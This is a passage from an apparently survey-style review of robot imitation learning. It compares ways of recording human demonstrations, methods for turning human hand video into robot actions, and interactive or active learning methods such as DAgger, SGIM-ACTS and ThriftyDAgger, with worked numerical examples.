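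When the bodies differ, copying the tutor's movements (mimicry) can fail to reproduce the result. Copying only the result (emulation) loses the tutor's information about how to get there, so the robot needs a good inverse model, which it has to learn from its own attempts or from other demonstrations. In Nguyen and Oudeyer's fishing experiment, 25 numbers described a robot arm's movement and only two described where the float landed, so knowing the landing point leaves most of the movement undecided. Emulation can also ignore how the tutor moved, even when that matters. If the goal is only "cup on the table", the robot may spill the coffee on the way.

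Behavioural cloning is closer to mimicry, because the policy learns to predict the tutor's actions. But researchers can choose how to describe those actions. If they record the path of the wrist and leave out the angle of the elbow, a robot with a different arm can follow the same path using different joint angles.

### Ways of recording

Each recording method leaves a different part of the problem to solve.

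| Method | From tutor to recording | From recording to robot | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot records its own movement | Nothing to convert | Ties up a robot and an operator |
| Moving the robot by hand | The robot records its own movement | Nothing to convert | Ties up a robot, and the tutor may block its cameras |
| Handheld gripper | Small tracking errors | Little to convert if the robot has the same gripper | A special tool, which limits what the tutor can do |
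| Motion-capture gloves | Small tracking errors | Software converts the hand's movement | Gloves and trackers |
| Head-camera video | Software estimates the hand's movement | Software converts the hand's movement | Processing |

With the first two methods, the tutor solves the correspondence problem, for instance by working out how to turn a key with a gripper, and this takes time. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) counted about 45,000 recorded movements in 100 hours of human video but only about 8,000 in 100 hours of teleoperated data. The paper attributes the gap to long pauses and slow robot arms, though the two samples also contained different tasks. Amirian and colleagues cite an experiment in which people recorded 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands and 135 with a robot. Teleoperation also needs equipment, and even ALOHA, a two-armed system designed to be cheap,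 costs about $20,000 per station.

A handheld gripper gives the tutor the same two fingers as the robot. The best-known design is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), which Cheng Chi and colleagues published in 2024. It tracks its own movement. Lin and colleagues, whose work section 3 covers, used a gripper of this kind. But a person can move it to places the robot's arm can't reach, or faster than the arm can follow. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues also object, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), that such devices get in the way and make it hard to work naturally.

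Gloves leave the fingers free and can measure them even when they are hidden from the camera. Head-camera video interferes least with the tutor's work and is usually the cheapest to collect (section 7 covers prices), but software has to do both mappings.

### Turning a hand into a gripper

Ma, Bi and other members of the *HumanScale* team later published a conversion method for grippers. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, describe each hand by the wrist's position and orientation and by one number, g, for how far the gripper should open. For recordings with tracked fingers, they calculate it from the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

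g = (d − d_closed)/(d_open − d_closed)

Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1. If a closed hand measures 1 centimetre and an open one 9, a gap of 5 centimetres gives g = 0.5, a half-open gripper. The formula ignores the other three fingers, so a person who holds a cup by hooking the middle finger through its handle may appear to be holding nothing.

Datasets differ in their reference distances, the direction of the camera's axes and the definition of the wrist's orientation, so the same numbers can describe different movements. To measure the effect, the researchers pretrained one model on 1,000 hours of video from four sources after matching their conventions, and another on the same video without matching. They then trained both on robot demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks. Matching raised the success rate from 72.0% to 77.5% in the scenes used for the demonstrations,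 and from 43.2% to 52.2% with new backgrounds and tabletops.

Robots with fingers need a more detailed conversion. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a project led by NVIDIA, tracks 21 points on each human hand. Software then searches for the angles of a robot hand's 22 joints that best match those points within the joints' limits. The researchers compared this with two simpler descriptions of the action. When trained only on wrist movement, the robot often grasped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. When it was trained on fingertip positions, small errors often led to implausible joint angles, and the robot lost its grip.

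### EgoScale

Zheng and colleagues pretrained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of head-camera video covering 6,015 tasks in homes, shops, workshops and other places. They then used a two-armed robot to test it on five tasks, including separating one card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. Their final policy had an average success rate 54% higher than a policy without pretraining.

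More video helped. With no other preparation before training on the test tasks, the average completion score rose from 0.30 after 1,000 hours to 0.71 after 20,000, where 1 is perfect. The model's error L in predicting human movements in new videos closely followed

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

where D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but L would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands. Each doubling of the video lowers the error by about 0.002.

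However, the final policy needed two more kinds of data.

| Stage | Data |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 20,854 hours of human video |
| Matching human and robot | 344 tabletop tasks, each with about 30 human and 5 robot demonstrations |
| Learning the test task | 100 robot demonstrations, or 20 for rolling a shirt |

The matching stage used about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings. The tutors wore gloves and wrist trackers, and their cameras were in the same positions as the robot's. This was much less data than the pretraining video, but the tutors had to record it specially, in scenes that matched the robot's.

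After these stages, the policy could learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 matched human demonstrations. It scored 0.88 for folding a shirt and 0.55 for unscrewing three water bottles, each with its own set of 101 demonstrations. Policies that skipped either of the first two stages failed. Human demonstrations replaced most of the robot demonstrations, but the tutor still had to give about a hundred for each new task or bottle.

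### Video recorded for a particular task

Physical Intelligence, which develops the π0.5 model, tested whether human video can teach a robot something missing from its own data. Kareer and colleagues chose four tasks similar to ones in their robot demonstrations. For example, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human video showed eggs being sorted by colour. People recorded 14 hours of video in total, repeating each task and keeping their hands in view. The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts of human and robot data.

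| Task | New in the human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | The objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows show success rates, and the others show the share of objects or eggs that the robot placed correctly.

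The software converted only the position and orientation of the hand. Kareer and colleagues consider it hard to judge from video how far a hand is open while it holds something, so the policy learned from robot data alone when to open and close its gripper. This works if the robot can already grasp an egg and only needs to learn which carton to put it in, but it wouldn't work if the grip were new.

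Human video helped the model only after pretraining on varied robot data. The model gained nothing from human video when it had no robot pretraining, or when the pretraining covered only a quarter of the full variety of scenes and tasks. On the dresser task, human video didn't help even with half the variety, and may have made the policy worse. The gains were largest when pretraining also included other kinds of robot. The benefit of cheap human demonstrations of a new task therefore depended on a large collection of expensive robot demonstrations of other tasks.

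The researchers also compared human video with data from the robot itself. On the egg and dresser tasks, similar amounts of each worked about equally well. On the table-clearing task, the robot's own data was much better. Like human video, 400 demonstrations from a different robot arm helped on that task, but less than the robot's own data did. For training the policy, human video may be much like data from another kind of robot.

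### Everyday video

Most people who appear in videos aren't trying to teach a robot. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used 532 cooking videos filmed by several cameras at once, which let them locate the hands accurately and produce over 28 hours of training data. They trained policies on the videos together with robot demonstrations of six tasks, such as stacking and pouring, and tested the policies with new objects and backgrounds.

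| Robot demonstrations per task | Robot data only | With cooking videos | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.0% | 41.7% | 29.7 |
| 250 | 32.5% | 53.6% | 21.1 |
| 500 | 53.6% | 66.1% | 12.5 |

Training on 250 robot demonstrations plus the videos worked as well as training on 500 robot demonstrations alone. The videos helped less as robot data increased, so a laboratory that already has many demonstrations of a task has less reason to add them. But the same videos served all six tasks, so the cost of collecting and processing them doesn't rise with each new task.

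Both of Argall's mappings affected the success rate. With 150 robot demonstrations per task, replacing the accurate hand positions with estimates from a single camera cut success from about 42% to 24.7%. Using the same parts of the network to read and produce both human and robot actions, while keeping the accurate positions, cut it to 17.5%. The averages have wide margins of error, but adding artificial noise to the hand positions also lowered success, and more noise lowered it further.

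The researchers also replaced the cooking videos with 145 hours from *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The full dataset has 829 hours of video covering 194 tabletop tasks, recorded with a headset that tracked every finger joint. Although the 145-hour sample was five times as long as the cooking data, success was only 19.4%. Li, Prakash and colleagues suggest that the variety of scenes matters more than the number of hours.

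### Can human video beat robot data?

In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues pretrained two world-action models, which predict future video as well as actions, one on 5,000 hours of human video and the other on 5,000 hours of robot data. They then trained both on 1,500 robot demonstrations covering 15 tasks. On new recordings of those tasks, the two models had similar prediction errors (0.0067 with human video, 0.0071 with robot data). On 25 other tasks, the model pretrained on human video had an error about 20% lower (0.0204 against 0.0254).

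These figures measure how well a model predicts recorded robot movements, and section 2 explains why a policy can predict well and still perform badly. The paper also reports trials on a real robot with unfamiliar objects. The model pretrained on human video succeeded 90% of the time, while a model with neither human nor robot pretraining never succeeded. The trials show that pretraining on human video helps a lot, but they don't compare it with pretraining on robot data.

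*Open-HumanWAM* measured how many robot demonstrations human video can save. Ma, Li and colleagues pretrained models on different amounts of video, then trained each on 5 to 50 demonstrations per task for 50 simulated tasks. When tested with new backgrounds and tabletops, models pretrained on 5,000 hours of video did better with 5 demonstrations per task (250 in total) than models without video pretraining did with 50 (2,500 in total).

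Human video helped less in familiar scenes. With 10 demonstrations per task, 5,000 hours of video raised the success rate from 34.5% to 50.1%. A stronger version of the model, trained on 50 demonstrations per task, succeeded 87.9% of the time in familiar scenes without human video, and between 87.4% and 89.0% of the time with 100 to 50,000 hours of it. With new backgrounds, its success rate rose from 29.2% without video to 73.2% with 50,000 hours. Once the robot has enough demonstrations of a task in one place, human video mainly helps it do the same task elsewhere.

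The team also tested a real robot on 20 tasks without training it on demonstrations of them. The policy instead received a picture of the desired result, which makes this a form of emulation. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised average success from 20.0% to 30.5%. A later version, after more training on robot data, could even follow pictures that showed a human hand. Preparing a picture takes far less work than recording 50 demonstrations, but a robot with a 30.5% success rate still needs more training.

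### Which movements carry over?

More human video improves predictions of some parts of a robot's movement more than others. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of robot training fixed and increased the human video a hundredfold, from about 18 hours to about 1,850. The error in predicting the position of a real robot's wrists fell by 20.2% for a vision-language-action model and by 18.8% for a world-action model. Errors in the wrist's rotation, which matters for tasks like turning a key, and in the positions and angles of the fingertips showed no consistent improvement.

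Yuan and colleagues suggest that errors in tracking hands hide small finger movements more easily than large wrist movements. Human and robot hands can also differ in how they keep hold of an object. In simulation, the hundredfold increase raised success from 38.3% to 43.8% for one model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other. Each rate comes from 240 rollouts, so either gain could be due to chance, though both models improved by about the same amount.

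These results seem to conflict with EgoScale's success at tasks that depend on the fingers. One possible reason is that Yuan and colleagues described the hand by its fingertips, while EgoScale's main method used joint angles. Fingertip descriptions also gave inconsistent results in EgoScale. EgoScale also had over ten times as much video, and its matching stage used gloves. Nobody has yet varied these three factors separately in one experiment.

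### What newer datasets offer

HubEgo-100K, which Amirian and colleagues released in November 2026, covers many people and places. Its first version contains 10,124 hours recorded by 12,227 people who wore phones on their heads while doing their own work. The 30 categories of work include many trades, and 83% of the hours come from workplaces. The team counts 15,548 environments, treating each person's kitchen or workshop as one. The team plans to extend the dataset to 100,000 hours.

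Every recording comes with a written description and data from the phone's motion sensors. At least one hand is visible in 94.7% of the video frames that the team sampled, and both hands in 76.3%. This matters because poor video can make a policy worse. In a study by Long and colleagues, cited by Amirian and colleagues, adding unfiltered everyday video gave worse results than training on robot data alone. Adding only the quarter of the footage with a steady camera and a visible hand gave better results, although the differences were only one or two percentage points.

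Unlike EgoDex, HubEgo-100K doesn't include finger positions, so anyone training a robot to copy the movements has to estimate those positions from a single camera. The team has not yet published any robot tests, so the dataset's value for robots is inferred from studies of other data.

### More tasks or more robots?

Adding a task doesn't usually require a new conversion. Software that turns a tracked hand into a gripper's position and opening can convert a recording of someone closing a drawer in the same way as one of someone picking up a cup. The conversion depends on how people recorded the data and on which robot will use it. With five kinds of recording and three robots, converting each combination separately would require 15 conversions. If all the recordings go through a common format, as in *Open-HumanWAM*, the total falls to eight, one for each kind of recording and one for each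 robot.

A new task can still expose a weakness in the conversion. A team might clone drawer-closing, cup-lifting and table-wiping without tracking fingers, then find that turning a key requires finger tracking. It would have to improve the conversion or ask a tutor to operate the robot. A longer list of tasks is more likely to include one like this. Most of the methods also need some robot demonstrations of each task or a similar one, so human video reduces the work of adding a task but seldom eliminates it.

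Each new type of robot adds work because it has its own reach, hands and cameras. Zheng and colleagues tested EgoScale on a second robot, a humanoid with three-fingered hands. Human pretraining raised the robot's success rate by over 30 percentage points on both test tasks, but the researchers had to add data from this robot to the matching stage and give the network separate parts for its hands.

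Suppose a laboratory has human video of 100 tasks and needs 20 robot demonstrations of each. It needs 2,000 demonstrations for one type of robot, or 6,000 for three types if demonstrations from one can't be used for another, although the same human video serves all three. The transfer results in section 4 suggest that sharing demonstrations between robots can reduce the total. But in the worst case, the number of demonstrations grows with the number of tasks multiplied by the number of robot types, so a laboratory that uses the same robot for everything needs more only as it adds tasks.

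## Can the learner save the tutor's time by choosing what to ask?

A tutor who decides alone what to record can't see what the policy already does well, so some recordings add little. For example, more demonstrations of the same scene soon stop helping (section 3). A robot that tracked its own performance could stop the tutor at that point and ask for demonstrations in a different room.

In active imitation learning, the learner influences which demonstrations it gets and how often. Nguyen takes this definition from a 2007 paper by Shon and colleagues and sorts the methods by four choices: what, how, when and whom to ask.

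DAgger has the tutor give the right action for every situation the policy reached. A learner could instead ask for a whole movement, a result to aim at, or the steps that make up a task. The tutor's answer might be a demonstration, spoken advice, a score or a label, and saying "open the lid first" is quicker than steering an arm through the movement. The tutor can help at the start, on a fixed schedule, after noticing a mistake or when the learner asks. To notice mistakes, the tutor has to watch the robot all the time, which can be unnecessary if the learner asks for help. The choice of tutor also matters, because no tutor is good at everything (section 6).

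### Asking where progress is fastest

In Nguyen's own framework, socially guided intrinsic motivation, the robot makes most of these choices using a single number, its learning progress, which is the recent improvement in how closely it can reach a goal. In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. Here it means that the robot receives no outside reward and prefers whatever it is currently getting better at.

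A strategy is a way of gathering experience, such as practising alone or copying a particular tutor. Each strategy has a price, κ, which stands for a tutor's time, energy or willingness to help. In her thesis, Nguyen multiplies progress by κ, although she calls κ a cost. Taken literally, this would make the robot prefer expensive tutors. The papers that introduced the algorithms divide instead:

interest = average recent progress / κ

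In *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals*, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2012) set κ to 1 for practising alone and 2 for any request to a tutor. Their algorithm, SGIM-ACTS, repeats the following steps.

1. The learner picks a group of similar goals and a strategy together, usually favouring pairs with high interest. It then picks a goal from that group.
2. If the strategy involves a tutor, the learner asks for a demonstration. It then mimics the tutor's movement, with small variations, or emulates the tutor's result (section 8). Otherwise, it practises its own goal.
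3. It compares how close it can get to the goal before and after these attempts.
4. It updates the interest of that pair, using only recent results.
5. When a group has collected enough attempts, the learner splits it where interest differs most, so that it can treat easy and hard goals differently.

The learner subtracts the lowest interest from every option's interest and draws an option with probability proportional to what remains, so it doesn't always take the option with the highest interest. Here is one round with invented numbers and a single group of goals.

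| Option | Average recent progress | κ | Interest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practise alone | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 22% |
| Ask tutor A | 0.30 | 2 | 0.15 | 78% |
| Ask tutor B | 0.16 | 2 | 0.08 | 0% |

Tutor B has the lowest interest, so the learner stops choosing it, although asking B brings more progress than practising alone. In the experiments, 5% of the choices were completely random, so the learner would still occasionally ask a tutor like B. If the learner multiplied progress by κ, practising alone would have the lowest interest, and the learner would stop choosing that instead.

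Suppose the learner averages its last five results and its next three requests to A bring progress of only 0.05 each. A's average falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and A's interest falls to 0.075, the lowest of the three. The learner now practises alone 83% of the time and asks B the other 17%. It therefore stops asking A once A's help brings little progress, without being told that A has nothing left to teach.

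The value of κ also matters. If κ were 4 for both tutors in the first round, the learner would practise alone 63% of the time and ask A 37% of the time. But the method gives no way to decide whether 2 or 4 is right. Progress is measured as a change in distance from a goal, and a tutor's help is measured in minutes or dollars, so someone has to decide how much progress is worth a minute or a dollar. A fixed κ is also the same for a ten-second demonstration as for a ten-minute one.

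### Choosing among three tutors

Nguyen and Oudeyer tested SGIM-ACTS on a simulated arm with one joint. It learned to throw a ball to a given distance and height, and to place a ball at a given angle, which required the arm to be almost still at the end. Fourteen numbers described each movement.

The three tutors were programs. The first was good at throwing and the second at placing. The third placed the ball as well as the second, but the learner misread two of the 14 numbers that described this tutor's movements as their opposites, a simple version of the correspondence problem. The learner could practise alone, or mimic or emulate any of the three tutors, which gave it seven strategies.

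After 8,000 movements, SGIM-ACTS had a lower average error over the two tasks than random movements, practice alone, or any method that always used the same tutor in the same way. It rarely mimicked the third tutor, whose movements it misread, but it emulated the second and third about equally often, since their results were equally good. It rarely asked the throwing expert about placing. It practised alone more as it improved.

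The comparison favours SGIM-ACTS, because a method tied to the throwing expert was bound to do badly at placing. Choosing strategies at random would have been a stronger baseline. In her thesis, Nguyen describes a 2013 experiment that included random choice. One tutor gave varied demonstrations and another kept repeating a few. The repetitive tutor reduced the performance of the robot that chose at random, but not of the one that chose by progress.

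The learner also uses up requests finding out which tutors are good at which tasks. Suppose it needs five results to judge one way of asking a tutor on one task. With six ways of asking, it needs 30 requests for one task and 3,000 for 100 tasks, unless what it learns about a tutor on one task carries over to others. Nguyen and Oudeyer say that the method should in principle scale to more types of task, but they tested it on two types.

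### Discovering how tasks fit together

*Intrinsically Motivated Open-Ended Multi-Task Learning Using Transfer Learning to Discover Task Hierarchy* (Duminy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm, SGIM-PB, that can also ask how to split a task into two simpler ones. To move a blue disc, for example, the robot touches the disc and then touches the place where it should go. If the robot can already touch any point on the table, it doesn't need a demonstration of the whole movement. It can also try splits on its own, and split the parts again.

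The researchers used one arm of an industrial robot and a table that displayed two virtual discs. The tasks built on one another.

| Task | Simpler tasks it can combine |
|---|---|
| Touch a point | None |
| Move one disc | Touch a point, touch another |
| Position both discs | Move one disc, move the other |
| Make a sound that depends on the discs' positions | Move one disc, move the other |
| Keep the sound going (real robot only) | Make the sound, touch a point |

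Practising alone carried a penalty of 1, asking for a split 5, and asking for a movement 10. All the tutors were again programs or stored sets of examples.

In simulation, the researchers ran each method ten times, with 25,000 attempts per run. Learners without tutors never achieved any of the combined tasks. SGIM-ACTS, which could ask only for movements, had 102 demonstrations available. SGIM-PB had 11 demonstrations of touching the table, plus tutors that generated splits on request. It had a lower error than SGIM-ACTS after 2,000 attempts and finished with the lowest error of all the methods.

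On the real robot, SGIM-ACTS had 62 demonstrations of movements. SGIM-PB had nine, plus 53 splits taken from the same examples as SGIM-ACTS's other 53 demonstrations. SGIM-PB again did better, by a wider margin on the harder tasks. Neither learner had a tutor for keeping the sound going. SGIM-ACTS never managed it, but SGIM-PB did by combining making the sound with touching the table. The robot therefore added a task without new demonstrations, although the researchers had told it in advance which properties of the sound to control, and the new task was a combination of old ones. Each method had only one run, so luck may have played a part.

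Learning took far more of the robot's time than the tutor's. At about a minute each, 62 demonstrations would take an hour to record, but each learner then practised for a month. The total of 62 also excludes repeat requests for the same demonstration, which the learner could make. A human tutor would have to repeat the demonstration each time unless the robot kept the recording.

In another simulation, a few answers requested during learning were about as useful as a large collection given at the start, but not clearly better. The researchers gave one left-arm learner all the splits that a right-arm learner had tried in 25,000 attempts. It did slightly better at first, but a learner that only asked for splits as it went along soon caught up. The learner given the large collection also picked up the right-arm learner's bad habits, such as planning to move both discs when the task was to move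 one.

Some learners look for such hierarchies without a tutor. Nguyen's thesis describes one such algorithm, CHIME, in which nobody gives the robot a list of tasks. When the robot finds that it can control something new, it creates a task for controlling it, and it can use that task as a step in others only after becoming good enough at it. A mobile robot learned to control its own position first, then an object's, and then to push one object with another. But SGIM-PB's predecessor, which also learned without tutors, was among the methods that never managed the combined tasks at the table. In an earlier experiment it had learned to draw and to play a video game with joysticks, so whether a robot can do without a tutor depends on how likely it is to succeed by accident.

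### Watching without asking

*CLIC* (Fournier, Colas and colleagues, 2019) also uses learning progress, but its learner watches another agent, called Bob, instead of asking for anything. Bob pursues his own goals, and his actions happen to show how some objects work. The learner chooses which of Bob's actions to imitate and which objects to practise with.

The learner's progress on an object is the size of the change in its success rate, up or down, so it returns to skills it is losing. If success rises from 40% to 60% on one object, falls from 90% to 80% on a second and stays at zero on a third, the changes are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The learner makes 20% of its choices at random and the rest in proportion to these changes, so it picks the three objects 60%, 33% and 7% of the time.

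The tests used small grid worlds with six objects, and Bob was a program. When the learner could control all six objects and they were equally difficult, choosing by progress was no better than choosing at random. Choosing by progress helped when the learner could control only three objects, and helped more when it could control only one, because it stopped trying to copy what it couldn't do. When harder objects built on easier ones, the learner also stopped imitating Bob on the easy ones once it had mastered them.

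CLIC saves the learner's practice time rather than the tutor's. Its tutor, Bob, gives 25 demonstrations every 5,000 steps, however few of them are useful, and Fournier and colleagues say they didn't try to limit the number. The results suggest that choosing by progress helps little when a long list of tasks is all learnable and unrelated, and helps more when some tasks are impossible or already mastered.

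### Asking only when unsure

Other methods let people choose the tasks and focus on when the policy needs help. In confidence-based autonomy, which Sonia Chernova and Manuela Veloso published in 2009, the robot requests a demonstration when its confidence is too low. The tutor can also correct the robot at any time.

It is hard to decide where to set the threshold for asking for help. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) describe the 2009 threshold as three times the average distance between neighbouring examples in the data. If recorded positions were typically 2 centimetres apart, a robot using this rule would ask for help when it was more than 6 centimetres from the nearest one. Kelly and colleagues consider this rule arbitrary and say that choosing good measures of risk and thresholds is still an open problem.

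A common measure of doubt is disagreement between several networks trained on the same task. If five networks steer 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 degrees, the variance is 0.4. If they steer −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 degrees, it is 200, and the robot should probably ask the tutor.

HG-DAgger measures this uncertainty but lets the person decide when to intervene. The human driver watches, takes over when the car gets into an unsafe situation, steers it back to safety and then returns control. The system records only these recoveries. Kelly and colleagues argue that people give better examples when they have full control. In ordinary DAgger, control can switch between the driver and the car from moment to moment, so the car seems to respond late and drivers may overcorrect.

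They tested this on a two-lane road with parked cars to avoid. All the methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 recorded actions, then added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger and plain cloning, collided less and left the road less often. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy was in control more often. The researchers suspect the drivers' labels had got worse.

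Jang and colleagues used the same kind of supervision for more than half of their *BC-Z* demonstrations (section 3), so the approach can work on a large scale. It saves recording time, but the person still has to watch even when the policy makes no mistakes, and must react quickly when it makes one.

### Asking when the task is at risk

ThriftyDAgger lets the robot decide when to hand over control. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, point out that a familiar situation can still be difficult. A robot may have seen a ring just above a peg hundreds of times and still often fail to get it on. The algorithm therefore asks for help in either of two cases:

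- Novelty is high, meaning that several copies of the policy disagree about what to do.
- Risk is high, where risk is 1 minus the estimated chance of finishing the task from here.

The tutor sets a budget for requests instead of choosing thresholds. With a budget of 1%, the robot asks for help when novelty or risk is higher than in 99% of the situations it has visited. Since either can trigger a request, total requests may approach 2% of steps. In the main test, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. The robot takes back control only when its planned action is close to the person's and its estimated risk is below the usual level.

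In that test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Every method started with 30 demonstrations. The researchers gave plain cloning extra demonstrations to make up for the help the other methods received. With SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, two earlier methods, the robot requests help when it predicts that its action would differ too much from the person's.

| Method | Who starts an intervention | Interventions per episode | Human actions per episode | Success without help after training |
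|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | Nobody | – | – | 24 of 100 |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 |

The counts of interventions and actions cover only successful training episodes. ThriftyDAgger interrupted people least often but took more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger. This extra data may explain some of its higher success, but not all of it, because a version that ignored novelty took 35.1 human actions per episode and succeeded only 49 times. A version that ignored risk also succeeded 49 times.

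Whether ThriftyDAgger saves time depends on the cost of an interruption. Hoque and colleagues define the tutor's burden as

burden = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of interventions, I is the average number of human actions in each, and L is the time lost in switching, measured in actions. With the figures in the table, the burden is 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger. The two are equal when L is about 38. If switching costs less than 38 actions, HG-DAgger has the lower burden by this formula.

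However, the formula leaves out the time the tutor spends watching the robot. A successful HG-DAgger episode also included about 97 robot actions, and the tutor had to monitor all of them. If we count that monitoring, ThriftyDAgger takes less of the tutor's time, no matter how quick the switches are.

The researchers also tested the methods by asking ten participants to look after three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With HG-DAgger, the participants had to watch the robots, so they couldn't play.

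| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed by the robots | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed almost twice as many tasks as with the next best methods, and people got more of their own work done. Participants reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. This is stronger evidence that human time was saved than the SGIM experiments provide, because real people answered the requests. But each session lasted only 350 steps, and all three robots did the same task.

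On a real surgical robot that wound a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Plain cloning never succeeded. The two interactive methods needed similar numbers of human actions.

### When fewer questions don't save time

A robot can be confident and wrong, and then it doesn't ask for help. This happens if all the networks in a group have learned to brake only for the dashboard light (section 2), because they all give the same wrong output when a pedestrian appears. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate might catch some of these cases, but the robot has to learn that estimate too, and Hoque and colleagues trust it only in situations close to the training data. Lowering the threshold for asking would catch more mistakes but also lead to more unnecessary questions.

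The tutor also has to be available between questions. Suppose a robot asks ten questions an hour and each takes a minute to answer. A tutor who earns $30 an hour and can do nothing else in between costs $3 per question, although answering takes only 50 cents' worth of time. With three such robots, the cost falls to $1. With six, the tutor would be busy the whole hour and robots would often have to wait. Being on call may also be tiring, since the tutor can't fully concentrate on anything else. The card game captured some of this burden, but a short session can't show what being on call is like after eight hours.

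The remaining questions may also be harder. As a policy improves, it stops asking about easy situations and asks about difficult ones, such as a ring wedged against the side of a peg. If a robot goes from asking 100 questions that take 20 seconds each to 40 that take a minute each, the tutor's time rises from 33 minutes to 40. In the ring task, an average ThriftyDAgger intervention took about 50 human actions, compared with 14 for HG-DAgger, though much of that difference comes from ThriftyDAgger's strict rule for returning control to the robot.

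Harder questions may also need better tutors. Almost anyone can show a robot how to pick up a ring, but fewer people can free a jammed one. If a robot asks only about what it can't do, its tutors would need more skill as it improves, even if the number of tasks stayed the same. This could explain Nguyen's claim about the quality of tutoring, though she doesn't propose this mechanism.

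## Can a few demonstrations be made to cover more tasks?

A recording of someone pushing a plug into a socket has two parts, the approach to the socket and the push into it. The approach can follow almost any path, and it changes with the socket's position. The push has to be precise, but relative to the socket it's nearly the same every time. A policy trained by ordinary behavioural cloning has to learn both from examples, which is one reason it needs so many. Several methods calculate the approach geometrically and reuse the recorded push, so one recording works for many socket positions.

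### Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer

*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) calls the gripper's approach "alignment" and the push "interaction". The tutor moves the gripper into position first and records only the interaction. The paper's method, Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer (MT3), stores each recording with a short description.

1. Software finds the target object in the image from a depth camera and turns it into a set of 3D points.
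2. It looks up the stored demonstrations of the same skill, such as "open bottle".
3. A neural network condenses each object's shape and pose into a list of numbers, and the software picks the demonstration with the most similar list.
4. The software estimates how far the object has moved and turned since that demonstration. It applies the same shift and rotation to the gripper's recorded starting pose, and a motion planner takes the gripper there.
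5. The robot replays the recorded movement without looking again.

Suppose that in the demonstration the gripper started 10 centimetres to the right of a mug. The mug is now 30 centimetres further right and 20 centimetres further back, and has been rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise. The gripper's starting point moves and turns with the mug, so the gripper now starts 10 centimetres behind the mug. From there the robot replays the same movement, such as going forward 10 centimetres and closing the gripper.

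The networks that compare shapes and estimate poses already exist, so adding a task only requires saving another recording. No policy is trained on the new task, so adding it can't worsen performance on the others as section 4 describes.

### Fifty tasks with the demonstrations of ten

Dreczkowski and colleagues compared MT3 with cloning in 3,450 rollouts on a real one-armed robot. In the ordinary version, one policy learned both phases of every task. In three other versions, the researchers separated the phases and used cloning for one or both. They calculated 1,000 simulated approaches per demonstration for any policy that had to learn alignment, so the tutor never had to demonstrate the approach.

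The first experiment covered 12 tasks, with between one and 50 demonstrations of each. MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than every other method did with 50. Two cloned policies, one for each phase, also did better than a single policy trained on the same demonstrations, so separating the phases helped even without stored recordings. But the methods that separated the phases had nearly stopped improving at 50 demonstrations per task, while the single policy improved quickly between 10 and 50. The researchers expect the single policy to overtake the others with enough data, though it didn't in their tests.

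The second experiment spread a fixed total of 150 demonstrations over 10 tasks (15 each), 30 tasks (5 each) or 50 tasks (3 each). The extra tasks applied the same ten skills to new objects. The table shows how success changed with the number of tasks.

| Method | Tasks in the data | Tasks with new objects |
|---|---|---|
| MT3 | Fell | Rose |
| Two cloned policies, one per phase | Fell | Rose |
| One cloned policy | Rose | Rose |

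MT3 was the most successful method throughout, but its success on familiar tasks fell because it sometimes had to choose between a recording of the right mug at the wrong angle and one of a different mug at the right angle.

The single cloned policy did about as well with 150 demonstrations of 50 tasks (3 per task) as it had with 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks (50 per task). Toyota's pretraining results in section 4 couldn't separate the effect of more tasks from that of more recordings. Here the number of recordings fell while the number of tasks grew, so variety itself must have helped. However, the result is mainly about new objects. It fits Lin and colleagues' finding in section 3 that new objects and places help more than repeats, but it doesn't show that learning to fold shorts makes it easier to learn to open a box.

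### A thousand tasks in 17 hours

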